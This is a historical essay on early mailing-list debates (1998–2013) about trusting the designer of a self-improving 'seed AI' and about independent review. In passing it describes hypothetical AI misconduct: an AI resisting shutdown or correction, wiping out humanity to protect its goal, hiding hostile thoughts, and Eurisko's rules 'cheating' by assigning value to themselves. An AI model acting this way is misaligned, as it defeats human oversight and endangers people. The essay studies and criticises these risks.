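# Whether to trust the designer of a self-improving AI: the early debate over independent review, 1998 to 2013

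## The mailing lists, the idea of a seed AI, and what review could mean

Between the late 1990s and 2013, a small circle of programmers, scientists and futurists argued about an artificial intelligence that would rewrite its own program and so become more intelligent than the people who wrote it. Most of the argument took place on two mailing lists, Extropians and SL4. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was eighteen when the argument began, intended to build such a machine. Everyone else had to decide how far to believe him, or any other designer, about whether it was safe.

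### Two lists and an institute

The extropians wanted to use technology to get past the limits of biology, and took their name from an invented opposite of entropy. The Observer (1995) found among them "computer programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists, and libertarians". Perry Metzger started their mailing list, and Max More, the president of the Extropy Institute, dated it to 1991 in *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation* (2001). In a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, one of the founders of the institute recalled that two graduate students with no money had set the institute up. The same comment names the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney and the novelist Charles Stross among the people who wrote for the list or read it. Eugen Leitl, another regular, became a persistent critic of Yudkowsky's plans there. *An interactive version of the extropians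 mailing list* puts the archive at about 256,000 messages now, so it is hard to show that nobody on the list ever raised a given point.

Yudkowsky admired the Extropians list but found it impractical. He set up a new list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about greater-than-human intelligence as fast as possible. Its charter, *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), described the Extropians' favourite topics as spectacular technology, "anarchocapitalistic ethics" and policy in the remote future. He wrote that members complained there was too little talk of what to do now. His own list would admit only people he approved. Apart from brief mentions, it excluded ethics, and it also excluded the question of whether a given future was desirable at all. A member could answer an article once, and its author could reply. To continue, a member had to take the argument to the Extropians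 list or write a counter-article as good as the original and post it at least a week later. These rules were sensible for getting something built, but they left little room for a sustained argument with a designer.

The name of the SL4 mailing list is short for "Shock Level 4", the top of Yudkowsky's scale for how startling a future people could contemplate calmly. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the list's first message to 6 February 2000. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky told newcomers that the list preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics". SL4's chat room ran on the same machine as the Extropy Institute's, and its web page mentions "considerable overlap" between the regulars of the two.

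The Singularity Institute came out of this circle. In September 1999 Yudkowsky, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, asked the Extropians how such organisations had found their first members and money, and added that they could surely guess why he was asking. A few months later he posted a strategy document to the list, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999). It proposed a nonprofit that would pay for a self-improving AI with an open-source core, which any programmer could read and change. On 27 July 2000 he founded the Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. After the founding, he added a note to the plan saying that the Institute no longer intended to work in the open and that a private research team would design the AI. By then he had written the designs, founded the list where people discussed them, and become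 a research fellow at the Institute, which meant to carry them out.

Yudkowsky has since changed his mind about the prospects. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that he treated his early programme as a failure in an online debate that returned to the old questions with More and two other veterans of the list, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More.

### A program that rewrites itself

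Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI", according to LessWrong's *Seed AI*. In a May 2000 notice on the website of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, he described it as an AI that can "understand and rewrite its own source code". People would write the first version, which would be well below human intelligence in general but have some skill at reading and changing programs. It would look for a way to improve its own code and make the change. The new version would be a slightly better programmer, so it could find and make improvements that the old one had missed, and the cycle would repeat.

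Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around 1980, was a crude forerunner of the seed AI. It consisted almost entirely of rules of thumb, some of which could alter other rules, including the ones doing the altering. One rule, for example, turned "investigate extreme cases" into "investigate cases close to extremes". Eurisko was also an early warning, because parts of the program had "cheated" by assigning value to themselves, as Yudkowsky (2001) mentions in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the Institute's treatise on building a benevolent AI.

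In *Milestones for GISAI*, posted to SL4 in August 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) divided the work into three stages. In the first, the program modifies itself without understanding what it is doing, while its programmers try to give it general intelligence. In the second, it begins to understand its own design and rewrites itself from the language its programmers used into machine code of its own making. In the third, its skills rise to human level and then past it. From the second stage on, Yudkowsky wrote, the programmers' work looks "more like teaching and less like programming". This change matters a good deal to anyone hoping to inspect such a system, because the inspector would no longer be reading code that people wrote and could explain.

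In September 1998, during two weeks of debate about the Singularity, Hanson pressed Yudkowsky on how fast the cycle of self-improvement would run. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) preserves a sample of that debate. Hanson pointed out that human beings have been making themselves more capable for a very long time, and that they take the large, easy improvements first, which leaves harder ones for later. A whole economy also improves together, and most of the growth comes from many small gains. He asked why one isolated program should find a long run of large, easy improvements.

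In *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) began his answer by appealing to his own authority, writing "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". He then argued that a seed AI, unlike evolution acting on humans, improves the thing that does the improving. Each gain in intelligence therefore either produces enough further gain to keep the process going or fails to. He expected long bottlenecks broken by sudden leaps.

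A simple calculation, which is not in the exchange itself, illustrates the disagreement. Suppose each unit of improvement lets the program find *k* further units in the next round. If *k* is one half, a first gain of 1 leads to 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, and the total levels off at 2. If *k* is 2, the gains run 1, 2, 4, 8 and keep growing without limit. So a modest difference in *k* can separate a program that stalls from one that runs away, which is roughly Yudkowsky's point. Hanson argued, in effect, that *k* would fall as the program used up the easy improvements. Neither argument determines how long a round takes. A runaway process with one round a year would leave people plenty of time to intervene, and Yudkowsky granted that the leap might be slow enough to watch. He also said that he wasn't certain.

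His later definitions of a *hard takeoff* varied on this point. In the treatise's glossary he gave it days or hours. In the SL4 message he gave no timescale, and described an AI that improves without significant further human help and does not stop until it is well past human intelligence. For the question of review, a hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability that leaves people no time to correct a mistake. A *soft takeoff* takes years or decades, as in LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, and leaves time for testing, peer review and regulation.

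In October 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) reported in *Re: 'friendly AI' research* that Ben Goertzel expected an AI whose intelligence would grow slowly, inside a human economy. Goertzel was chief technology officer of Webmind, a company trying to build a general AI. After Webmind collapsed, he started another such project, Novamente, and from 2007 to 2010 he was also the Singularity Institute's director of research. Others on the Extropians list doubted the hard takeoff for other reasons. In *how shall the singularity take off?*, Spike Jones (2001) imagined that a misguided lesser AI would obstruct its successors, much as some humans try to hold back knowledge, and so cause a soft takeoff or a series of failed takeoffs.

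### Why the first run would be the only run

Engineers usually find out that a design is wrong because it fails, and then they build a better one. A hard takeoff would take away their chance to build the better one. Suppose the designer has made a mistake in the AI's goals and nobody notices while the program is weak. The program improves itself past human ability before anyone sees the mistake in its behaviour. By then it may be able to prevent people from switching it off or changing it, and its mistaken goals give it a reason to do so.

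Yudkowsky contrasted the cautious futurist, who assumes that "someone can always pull the plug on the first version", with the cautious designer, who must assume the opposite and needs "zero nonrecoverable errors" on the way to superhuman intelligence. He compared the designer to a bridge engineer, who plans for more and heavier trucks than anyone expects. He made the task harder by also assuming that the AI could probably hide hostile thoughts if it tried, and that its programmers would make fundamental philosophical errors. His standard does allow mistakes that the AI itself would notice and repair, but safety then depends on the part of the design that does the repairing.

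Above all, the designer had to get the *supergoal* right in time. This is the top goal, from which an AI's other goals take their value. Yudkowsky passed on to the Extropians an example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, in which an AI asked to settle the Goldbach conjecture, an old problem about prime numbers, might wipe out humanity to stop anyone from interfering with the work. Yudkowsky used the name *Friendly AI* for an AI designed to be benevolent and to stay so as it changes itself. His glossary also gives the term a second sense, an AI that is in fact benevolent at the moment. A designer can say with some authority that an AI is Friendly in the first sense, but an outside reviewer would want to know whether it is also Friendly in the second.

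This argument is only as strong as the case for a hard takeoff, to which Hanson raised serious objections. Yudkowsky thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome, but he also argued that people who disagreed should prepare for one. An AI that controlled traffic would put a few million lives at risk, and a superhuman one would put billions, so on a strict count a 0.1% chance of the second should weigh as much as the certainty of the first. He did not accept strict counting himself, but he thought the comparison made a fair point about which scenario to prepare for. He hoped either to persuade Goertzel of his view or to get him to agree that it made sense to "overdesign" for the fast case anyway.

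Yudkowsky told SL4 that work on Friendliness should be finished before a hard takeoff began, or that the AI should at least have the main structure and some means of slowing its own takeoff by then. He could not say when a takeoff would begin. He knew of many abilities that should be enough to start one, but not which were required, so to be safe he assumed it could come even in the first of his three stages. A reviewer who waited for the program to show human-level intelligence might therefore be too late.

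### Four outside checks

If experience cannot correct the designer, somebody else might do it beforehand. Four ways of arranging this recur in the debates.

| Check | Who examines | What they see | Can they stop the project? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open criticism | Anyone who cares to read | Whatever the designer publishes | No |
| Expert panel before launch | Specialists, chosen by the designer or by someone else | The full design, and the program if the designer hands it over | Only if the designer has agreed to obey them, or if whoever controls the money or the computers enforces their verdict |
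| Government inspection | Officials and the experts they hire | Whatever the law obliges the designer to show | Yes, within the state's own territory |
| Checkable proof | Anyone who can follow the mathematics, or a proof-checking program | A precise claim about the design, its assumptions and every step | Not by itself |

Only some of these amount to *independent review*, which requires competent examiners who do not depend on the designer and whose verdict can stop or delay the work.

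The Institute practised open criticism. Yudkowsky offered his design papers for review, and in April 2001 he circulated a draft of the treatise as an "open commentary" version. That same week Adrian Tymes, drawing on his experience of building complex systems, told him he should go further and publish notes full enough for a stranger to build the system. Tymes called this "a practical prerequisite" to building it at all, in a message quoted in *Re: Making HAL Your Pal* (Arctic Fox, 2001). Such notes would have given critics more to work with, but they would also have helped anyone who wanted to build the system carelessly. Tymes was asking for disclosure, which gives nobody a veto, so the designer still decides whose objections count. In October 2000, Yudkowsky had told the Extropians that he had "written off" Minsky, who in his view had not got far with the problem and did not care to discuss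 it.

Much about a panel depends on who picks its members. In 2000 the people who had thought hardest about seed AI were largely already on these lists, and some were the designer's friends and others his rivals. Goertzel and Yudkowsky had agreed to put off their fuller discussion until each had read the other's design documents. This was a kind of expert examination, but neither man could delay the other's project.

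Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued on SL4 for government regulation and inspection of AI. He was still writing to newspapers about it in 2017, as his web page *The Reductionist Apocalypse* records. Regulation conflicted with the extropians' politics and with Yudkowsky's timetable. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky urged supporters to oppose regulation of AI and, if it passed, to evade it. He wrote that certain laws might force the project to move to Australia or even China. He wanted a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, before weapons built with nanotechnology could destroy humanity. By that reasoning, a five-year delay for inspection might do more harm than the mistake the inspector was looking for, and the same objection would have applied to a panel with a veto.

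Others can check a proof line by line, so they do not need to trust the person who wrote it. But a proof covers only what it states, and someone still has to judge whether the formal goal matches what people mean by benevolence. The lack of a proof also does not stop the project unless the designer has promised not to start without one. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected little from proofs. His "Law of Pragmatism" held that any kind of thinking with a provably correct implementation is too simple to contribute much to intelligence.

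## Extropians ask whom to trust with a seed AI, 1998 to 2002

Members of the Extropians list had only Yudkowsky's papers, his replies to their messages and their own opinion of him to go on. They had no proof to check, and no inspector was looking at his design. Three members, Billy Brown, den Otter and Eugen Leitl, argued with him at length about whom they could trust with a machine that might end up in charge of everybody. A designer could selfishly build a machine that serves himself, or he could mean well and make a mistake. Yudkowsky had fairly good answers to worries about selfishness, but much weaker ones to worries about mistakes.

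### Billy Brown proposes a tool

The exchange with Brown grew out of a disagreement with the philosopher Nick Bostrom about whether a superintelligent machine would also be moral. Bostrom doubted it, because some very intelligent people are wicked and a mind may recognise what is good without caring to do it. He wanted designers to give a superintelligence strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival, and to take as many precautions before launch as they had time for.

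Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer" because programmers who write values into an AI may write them badly. With a clumsy definition of "human", for example, the AI might keep people alive for ever while forbidding them to relieve their boredom or to upload (move their minds into a computer). He wanted to program the AI to look for correct answers instead, whatever those turned out to be. Errors in the first version would then either cancel out or build up, and he hoped they would cancel out. His argument against Bostrom relied on the fact that designers make mistakes, but he offered no way to find out beforehand which kind of error his own design contained.

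Billy Brown (1998) agreed that no group of humans could put lasting constraints on a mind able to rewrite itself, and asked why anyone should build one. He proposed following the design in Yudkowsky's paper *Coding a Transhuman AI*, with three changes that would turn it into a powerful tool. The tool would improve more slowly than a seed AI, but programmers could finish it much sooner. People might then use it to enhance themselves before any AI could take over. Yudkowsky replied to each proposed change the same day.

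Brown's first change was to leave out the complete goal system. The operators would give the AI a single goal, and the AI would stop running once it reached that goal. Yudkowsky replied that an AI may need goals and subgoals to solve any problem that comes in parts. He also doubted that the programmers would get the goal system they thought they had written. It is hard to separate a goal from a statement about a goal, so the AI might reason its way from the top goal to new aims without using the programmed goal system at all.

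The second change was to leave out full self-awareness, so that the program's modules would exchange information but none would think about thinking. Yudkowsky saw no clear line between the two. If module A can reason about module B, and B about A, then something in the system is reasoning about itself. A useful AI also has to learn from its past decisions. When it moves a rook and the game goes well, it must decide whether to credit the move or its way of choosing moves. He doubted that self-awareness would appear spontaneously, and worried more about "self-awareness we don't realize we've coded".

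Brown wanted an AI that could write and modify other programs but could not recode itself while running. Yudkowsky supposed that a person would then have to install each change, and he asked how a program that could not examine itself would document its work well enough for that person to understand it.

All three replies rested on a trade-off between usefulness and predictability. Yudkowsky thought that Eurisko, Lenat's program of self-altering rules, came closest to doing what Brown wanted, and that it would "collapse in a heap" if it couldn't monitor and improve itself.

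These are serious engineering objections. The one about documentation matters most for review, because a person who installs changes without understanding them is not much of a safeguard. But it also counts against Yudkowsky's own plan. If people could not follow the changes proposed by a restricted program, they would follow even less of what a seed AI did to itself. His remark that the real goal system may differ from the one the programmers wrote applies to his plan as much as to Brown's tool.

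Brown came back the next day with a more detailed plan. Programmers would begin with a modest code-writing program and sell it to pay for further research. After several years and several major revisions, someone might start to think about turning it into a seed AI. The programmers would then keep control by deciding on each improvement, telling the AI to write it, and adding the code themselves. He conceded that this could not last, because they would eventually make a sentient version by accident, but he thought it would give them about a decade. These programmers would belong to the project, so they would not be independent reviewers, but they could refuse each improvement before it was made, which nobody could do with a seed AI in a hard takeoff.

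Yudkowsky ended his answer to the three changes by asking Brown whether he really trusted humans more than AIs. Yudkowsky wrote that he might trust himself, Mitchell Porter, or the novelist Greg Egan, and could think of nobody else offhand, then added, "And I'd trust an AI over any of us." Brown replied that he did not trust any single being with unlimited power. He thought people would do better if a large community of near equals brought about the Singularity, because its members would constrain one another.

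Yudkowsky's remark makes some sense as a comparison of motives. People want power and deceive themselves about it, and a machine need not. But a person has to build the machine, and his mistakes go into it, so trusting the AI more than its designer requires first knowing that the designer did the job properly. Brown's community of equals gives some protection against both error and greed, since members can stop one another, provided they have not all made the same mistake.

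But Brown was not an ally of Bostrom's. On 9 December he told Bostrom and others to "trust the programmers on programming questions". His reason, oddly, was that programmers cannot write even a simple program without bugs, and a seed AI would have at least several hundred thousand lines of code that kept changing. He said a moral module would break if it was fixed and mutate if it could adapt, so the best anyone could do was to teach the AI to work out its own rules, and hope.

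### Den Otter trusts no one

In March 1999 Yudkowsky told the list that humanity had at most a 30% chance of surviving. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He thought 2020 was a realistic date for a seed AI, or 2006 if everything went well with Elisson, the AI he had designed in *Coding a Transhuman AI*. Given those odds, he was not going to be particular about the kind of Singularity.

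In *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, a list member who signed himself den Otter (1999) wrote that he would accept only a Singularity in which he personally became superhuman. If any other human or machine got there first, he argued, he would be completely at the mercy of a "Power", the list's term for a superintelligence. He concluded that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could upload and improve himself, and suggested moving to Mars in the meantime.

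Michael Lorrey thought this impractical, because the first uploads would be expensive and someone had to go first. "It is all a matter of trust", he wrote, and asked den Otter whom he trusted. Lorrey proposed vetting the candidates. Interviewers would use lie detectors and voice-stress analysers to find out what each candidate thought about integrity and keeping promises. Those who passed would take something like an oath of office, and those who failed would not be allowed to upload. Lorrey's interviewers could therefore have refused a candidate, a power nobody had over Yudkowsky. But they would have examined only the candidate's character, and faulty equipment could still damage an upload of excellent character.

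Den Otter replied that he trusted no one. He argued that vetting would catch poor liars and the openly unstable but miss the really dangerous people, who could trick the lie detector or bribe the investigators. The rich and powerful would not submit to it at all. He also asked who would decide what counts as ethical. Even a sincere altruist might turn murderous after becoming more than human, so a test passed beforehand would prove little. He proposed instead that a small group pool its money and brains and upload everyone at the same moment. A few months later, Max More told him that total control was undesirable even if More himself had it, since superintelligent beings would still gain from cooperation.

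Yudkowsky agreed that trusting humans was risky. He wrote that he would not trust any mind unless he could see its source code. He said he knew how human motivation works and how Elisson's would work, and he trusted Elisson over himself. This standard is reasonable, but stricter than he seems to have noticed. The other members had not seen Elisson's source code either. They had only a paper about it by Yudkowsky, whose judgement was in question. An AI that rewrites itself also soon runs on code that no person has read.

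Yudkowsky added that if a huge organisation had to choose a human to upload, it would be much more likely to pick someone like Lee Daniel Crocker, a list member who respected other people's goals, than den Otter. Crocker replied, "I wouldn't trust me if I were them", in a passage that Lorrey quotes. Crocker thought that nobody could yet prove which norms were right, so having people with other goals around kept him honest. But he said he was an altruist because he needed other people's cooperation, and he expected his attitude to change if he stopped needing it. If, as a superintelligence, he concluded that some of humanity's atoms had a better use, he would side with reason against humanity.

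Lorrey replied that this was the point of testing people first. He now also wanted hard-wired restrictions, modeled on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots, until perhaps 10,000 people had uploaded and could counterbalance any one of them. Crocker had raised a harder problem than den Otter's, because it didn't depend on anyone having selfish plans. He admitted that he could not vouch for the conclusions a much more intelligent version of himself would reach, however honestly it reasoned.

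### A truth that every superintelligence would reach

Yudkowsky did not think this was a problem. In his reply to Crocker, he wrote that neither of them would do anything irrevocable until he was so intelligent that he would have reached the same truth whatever ideas he had started with. The others therefore had "no reason to trust us less". The argument has three steps:

1. Some goals are correct in the way that facts are, whoever is looking.
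2. A mind that becomes intelligent enough will discover them, whatever its makers believed.
3. Once it has discovered them, it will act on them.

If all of this is true, a selfish designer's AI and a generous designer's AI end up with the same goals, and so does the AI of someone with a foolish moral theory. An outsider would then learn nothing useful by examining the designer's values, and even a selfish designer would have no reason to cheat. Yudkowsky returned to the argument in March 2000. He wrote that if he and den Otter were both superintelligent, and an objective third mind decided that they needed killing, they would agree and commit suicide.

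Den Otter rejected the first step because, as far as anyone knew, goals depended on who had them. For example, a snake has to eat a rodent to survive, while the rodent has to escape, and neither is wrong. Bostrom had already questioned the third step by distinguishing knowing what is good from wanting to do it.

A designer's mistakes can undermine the second step, because a mind will find the truth only if it reasons well and keeps reasoning well while it rewrites itself. Suppose a programmer makes an error in how the AI weighs evidence, and the AI uses that faulty method to judge whether its next version is an improvement. It may keep the fault, or make it worse, while becoming more capable in other ways. Yudkowsky himself had warned Bostrom of feedback into "intelligence and insanity". The argument gives a reason to skip a review of the designer's values, but even if there is a moral truth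 and every sound mind obeys it, someone still has to review his engineering to check that this mind is sound.

Yudkowsky was also less certain than the line about trust suggests. In the same message to Crocker, he wrote that everyone else had to weigh the risk that a superintelligence might stay sensitive to its starting point after all and the risk that some half-enhanced person might run amok on the way to superintelligence. The second risk was the one that worried him. A few days later, list member Lyle Burkhead wrote that the discussion would look bizarre to an outsider and compared its participants to Scientologists. Yudkowsky answered that there was no mysterious force to save people from "our own dumb mistakes". He later rejected the views he held in this period, including his confidence that intelligence would lead to morality.

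### "Who monitors the Sysop?"

Yudkowsky reopened the debate with den Otter a year later. This time, in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000), he planned for the possibility that there was no moral truth to find. In that case, an AI would carry out its designer's instructions for lack of anything better to do, which Yudkowsky called "momentum". He proposed instructing the AI to act as a "Sysop" (system operator). It would offer everyone the chance to upload, and it would stand between them and the physical world so that nobody could harm anybody else.

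If superintelligences do not converge on a common truth, the designer's instructions might govern everyone indefinitely, so it would matter a great deal what they are and whether the AI has understood them correctly. An outside reviewer would therefore have far more to do than if superintelligences did converge. Yudkowsky described the instructions as suggestions, and he hoped the AI would understand the wishes behind them well enough to supply any he had missed.

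Den Otter pointed out that a Sysop descended from a human design could easily have flaws, which might eventually turn it into almost anything. "Who monitors the Sysop?" he asked. A simple glitch would be enough to make the Sysop abandon its instructions, even if it never discovered some moral truth. He also found an inconsistency in Yudkowsky's position. Yudkowsky's theory held that only a superintelligence could find out what was right, but by forbidding harm in advance he assumed that he already knew.

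Yudkowsky had considered a "programmer override" but decided against it for the time being, because he believed that the public anxiety it would cause outweighed the danger of doing without one. The designers would have to get it right the first time, by which he meant that the design must tolerate flaws, not that it must have none. He also wrote that humans had evolved to be corruptible, and that an omniscient AI was no more likely to become corrupt than a robot was to lust after human women.

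That is a decent answer to a fear of selfish rulers, but den Otter had asked about a glitch. Yudkowsky wrote that den Otter had the right to hold him fully responsible for any failure to make an unbiased engineering estimate of the glitch's probability. This was honourable but of little practical use, because if he underestimated the risk and the glitch occurred, there might be no one left to hold him responsible.

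Meanwhile, on 14 March, he told the list that he wanted all the leading extropians and their organisations to reach a consensus on building a Sysop. He argued that a Sysop had at least a 30% chance of working, whereas without one a person had at most a 0.1% chance of surviving by uploading. "You just need to know the numbers," he wrote, dismissing instincts about freedom and Big Brother as irrelevant.

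Den Otter asked where the numbers came from and said he would support the plan if the evidence added up. Yudkowsky explained that the 0.1% followed from symmetry. If a thousand people upload and only one can win, each has one chance in a thousand. He said he had pulled the 30% "out of thin air". Den Otter pointed out that the true figure could then be anything, even less than 0.1%. He also doubted that highly rational uploads would fight to the death when they could make a truce backed by the threat of mutual destruction.

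Yudkowsky gave up the 30% figure and defended a range from 10% to 70%. He thought a higher figure was unjustifiable because so much was unknown, and because we see no sign of other civilisations, though we might expect to if many had come through their Singularities safely. He thought a figure below 10% was unjustifiable because nobody knew enough to show that failure was more than 90% likely. But the odds could be below 10% even if nobody could show it. If success took four independent steps, each with an even chance, the chance of completing all four would be about 6%. Den Otter accepted the range as somewhat optimistic but reasonable enough. He compared it to the odds of surviving an operation, and noted that here there would be no second try. The list was deciding whether to back a project based on its designer's guess about his own success, and someone else should have checked that guess.

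Yudkowsky's most direct answer to the worry about mistakes was that an AI able to improve itself ought to learn to overcome its programmers' errors, and even faults in its hardware. Den Otter replied that this would work only if the programmers got the basics right. "I'll answer for that", Yudkowsky wrote. Den Otter said the greatest danger was probably at the very beginning, when bad programming could distort the AI's mind before it could repair anything. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that a similar accident could drive an uploaded human insane. He would trust the seed AI over himself or den Otter, because its designers would have made it to tolerate change. This was a good argument against den Otter's plan to upload himself, but it did not make the AI any safer. In the same message, Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know whether he could sit down and write a goal system that was not fragile,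 though he expected to understand the problem better once he had an AI somewhat below human level.

Den Otter also suggested building between three and ten Sysops and having them vote. The idea came from the Space Shuttle, which had several main computers and carried out only commands that won a majority vote among them. Yudkowsky answered that several minds with the same architecture were "asking for trouble", and that a designer who wanted redundancy should build it into one mind, at many levels. He had a point about copies, since ten Sysops with the same design fault would all vote the same way.

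But he went further and called it anthropomorphic to think a committee more reliable than an individual. People believe in committees, he wrote, because they hope that different members' areas of wilful blindness will add up to something trustworthy. That may be a poor reason to build a committee of AIs, but it is a good reason to have a committee of human designers, whose blind spots are not all the same. He was stricter about other people's designs. When a member called sayke asked what would happen if he wanted to be the peacekeeper himself, Yudkowsky replied that he could not see sayke's source code and almost certainly would not trust it if he could.

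### Leitl and the burden of proof

In June 2002, a year after Yudkowsky's treatise on Friendly AI came out, Leitl (2002), in *RE: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, called it "dangerously irresponsible" to set off a fast Singularity on purpose. He argued that people still lived in slow biological bodies on one vulnerable planet, and that a runaway self-improving AI could kill them all. Until the danger had passed, he wanted to hold back the most dangerous experiments and develop technologies that would make people less vulnerable. AI at the level of an insect or a small mammal seemed safe enough to him.

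He also objected that a very small group would write down what it believed was the consensus of the day and leave a runaway AI to enforce it. Yudkowsky called this a misrepresentation. He wrote that, with the whole future at stake, any personal influence by the makers would be undue, and that even a two-thirds majority of every sentient being on Earth could be morally wrong. He therefore meant to build an independent moral philosopher rather than a proxy for anyone.

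Leitl answered that creating a seed AI at all would exert a large and irreversible influence on the future, and that he trusted nobody's judgement on that scale. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't either, which was why a Friendly AI had to be more than a proxy for its programmers. Leitl thought Yudkowsky had missed the point. He did not trust Yudkowsky, or "anybody who goes on two legs", to build a runaway seed, Friendly or otherwise. Yudkowsky wrote back, "Okay, turn the problem over to a Friendly AI". But a person would first have to build the Friendly AI and decide that it was ready. Leitl distrusted that decision, and the finished AI's good qualities could not justify it.

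Leitl then argued that the burden of proof was on the builder. He said Yudkowsky wanted to change all the rules and do something extremely dangerous, so his critics did not have to prove anything. Yudkowsky replied, "I decline to play burden-of-proof tennis." He added that he could just as easily say Leitl was proposing a regulation where none existed, so the burden was on Leitl.

The two proposals are less alike than that suggests. Legislators can repeal a bad regulation, whereas on Yudkowsky's own account nobody can undo a hard takeoff. His best reply would be that extinction during the delay is just as final. He believed something close to this, since he thought humanity would either launch a successful Singularity or die out. The dispute about the burden of proof therefore depends on how likely people are to destroy themselves by other means while they wait. Leitl is right to ask for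 proof first if that risk is small, but demanding proof could be fatal if the risk is large and immediate. Yudkowsky never showed that it was large, and his own deadline for a nanotechnology war has passed without one.

Leitl's case also had weaknesses, since he did not know the details of the design he was attacking. He complained that Yudkowsky kept sending people to an unreadable document of more than 800 kilobytes, probably the treatise, instead of answering a few direct questions. A designer who publishes at such length can disclose everything and still get very little criticism. But Yudkowsky could fairly say that he had answered the questions and that Leitl kept repeating them. Leitl acknowledged that research on Friendliness had some value, especially if it led to a "waterproof argument", and said he should probably read the document and annotate it.

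In the meantime he asked where the AI's moral standard would come from, how the AI would enforce it, and how it would develop in the long run. He also asked how a few people could work backwards from the result they wanted to a program they could write. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would enforce its standard by all means that were not evil. He did not know how it would develop, and saw his job as making sure that things went at least as well as they would under any human or group of humans. On writing the program, he said that a mind could help build itself once its makers had stated precisely what they wanted.

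His most substantial answer concerned the source of the standard. The AI would study its programmers' moral opinions to work out the process behind them, rather than copy the opinions themselves, and would absorb only what was not peculiar to those programmers. The programmers would serve as samples of humanity and would occupy "no privileged position". If Leitl was saner than Yudkowsky, a Friendly AI should listen to Leitl, no matter who had built it.

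This deals with selfish motives about as well as a design can. If it works, the makers get no more out of the AI than anyone else does. But the programmers have to write the part that distinguishes what is common to humans from what is particular to the programmers. If they misunderstand how to do that, only their misunderstanding goes into the AI, which gives them a kind of privileged position, though they never wanted it. Yudkowsky himself wrote that the AI could correct its makers' errors, but only those it could recognise as errors. The AI would be least able to find a fault in its own ability to recognise mistakes, so that is the obvious thing for another person to check.

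Yudkowsky expected a different judge, the AI itself. He told Leitl that a Friendly AI would presumably read their exchange one day and find the argument of whichever of them was thinking clearly to be forceful. The AI would therefore settle a dispute about itself after its launch, and a badly built AI would also reach a verdict.

Yudkowsky asked Leitl for another plan: "Kindly present an alternative!" Leitl had once sketched one in an online chat. A small group of uploads would hold off on improving their own intelligence, scan a few million people, and spread them over the solar system before anyone built an AI. Leitl now called the idea idiotic and said he had no specific scenario. Yudkowsky replied that he could not choose between his plan and one that did not exist, and would go with whichever someone had worked out in enough detail to examine. This is a fair point about planning, but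 it doesn't answer someone who thinks the design may contain a fatal error, because the error would still be there even if the design had no rivals. A patient may refuse a doubtful operation without knowing a better one, unless he is sure to die without it.

Hal Finney asked whether AI was likely to arrive before nanotechnology, a question neither man had dealt with. He thought nanotechnology might be the more urgent problem. As far as he knew, mainstream AI researchers had not endorsed Yudkowsky's blueprint, and he saw little evidence that the field was on course for human-level AI. He did not ask for those researchers to review the plan, nor did he say that Yudkowsky should wait for them.

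### Would delay help the worst builders?

From 1998 to 2002 Yudkowsky told everyone who wanted to go slowly that somebody worse would go faster. He told Brown that he was building a seed AI mainly "to beat the nanotechnologists", because he feared that tiny self-copying machines, known as grey goo, would consume the Earth within a few years. He argued that holding nanotechnology back would only put it in the hands of Saddam Hussein instead of Zyvex, a nanotechnology company. He also thought someone would eventually build a seed AI, especially if the source code of a restricted version like Brown's was in circulation, so safety depended on who built it and when. Brown did not believe in the grey goo. He wrote that even a fairly specialised molecular assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle, so progress would come in small steps and no group would get far ahead of the rest.

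Yudkowsky argued to den Otter that delay would lead to sabotage. If only one person could win, everyone would have a reason to wreck everyone else's project, and the longer this went on, the more likely war would become. He concluded that den Otter should want an AI as fast as possible, almost regardless of whether it was more likely to be kind or hostile. That would leave no time for anyone to examine the design.

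In his most careful version of the argument, he told Leitl that an attempt to slow research down slows nonprofit and university projects before commercial ones, commercial projects before military ones, and liberal democracies before rogue states. The people who obey a restriction tend to be the ones who least need it. Michael Roy Ames (2002) added that anyone could run such experiments on the millions of computers already in the world, and that the bad guys would go ahead even if the good guys held back. Lee Corbin, another member, feared that whoever skipped the safety work to save time would win, and so wanted to encourage the groups that did that work.

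Leitl thought that regulators could find the dangerous projects. He did not believe a team could write an AI by hand, and the only other route he knew of was to evolve one. That would take an enormous amount of hardware, and a billion machines would be much harder to hide than a few hundred. In a message of 13 June, he compared such work with genetic engineering on dangerous pathogens, which needs trained experts, special supplies and large facilities, and which governments already regulated. Observers might even notice a secret AI project by the sudden absence of well-known researchers. Rafal Smigrodzki objected that desktop computers would match the brain's hardware by about 2020. Regulators would then have to watch every computer and programmer in the world, which they could not do without uniting the great powers or fighting them.

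Much of this disagreement depends on how much computing power a seed AI needs. Yudkowsky expected that one would run in a basement, in which case a restriction would mostly bind the people who respect it. A restriction would be easier to enforce if a seed AI needed a building full of machines, because inspectors could find the building.

But even if Yudkowsky was right about who slows down first, hurrying the careful project is worthwhile only if its design is better than its rivals', and a careful designer with an undetected error may do as much harm as a careless one. Someone other than the designer has to examine the work to find out whether it is better. Leitl wanted a ban on runaway seeds until the danger had passed, and he too made no provision for outsiders to approve or reject Yudkowsky's design. A few months of examination would have reduced the careful project's lead far less than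 the decades-long ban Leitl had in mind.

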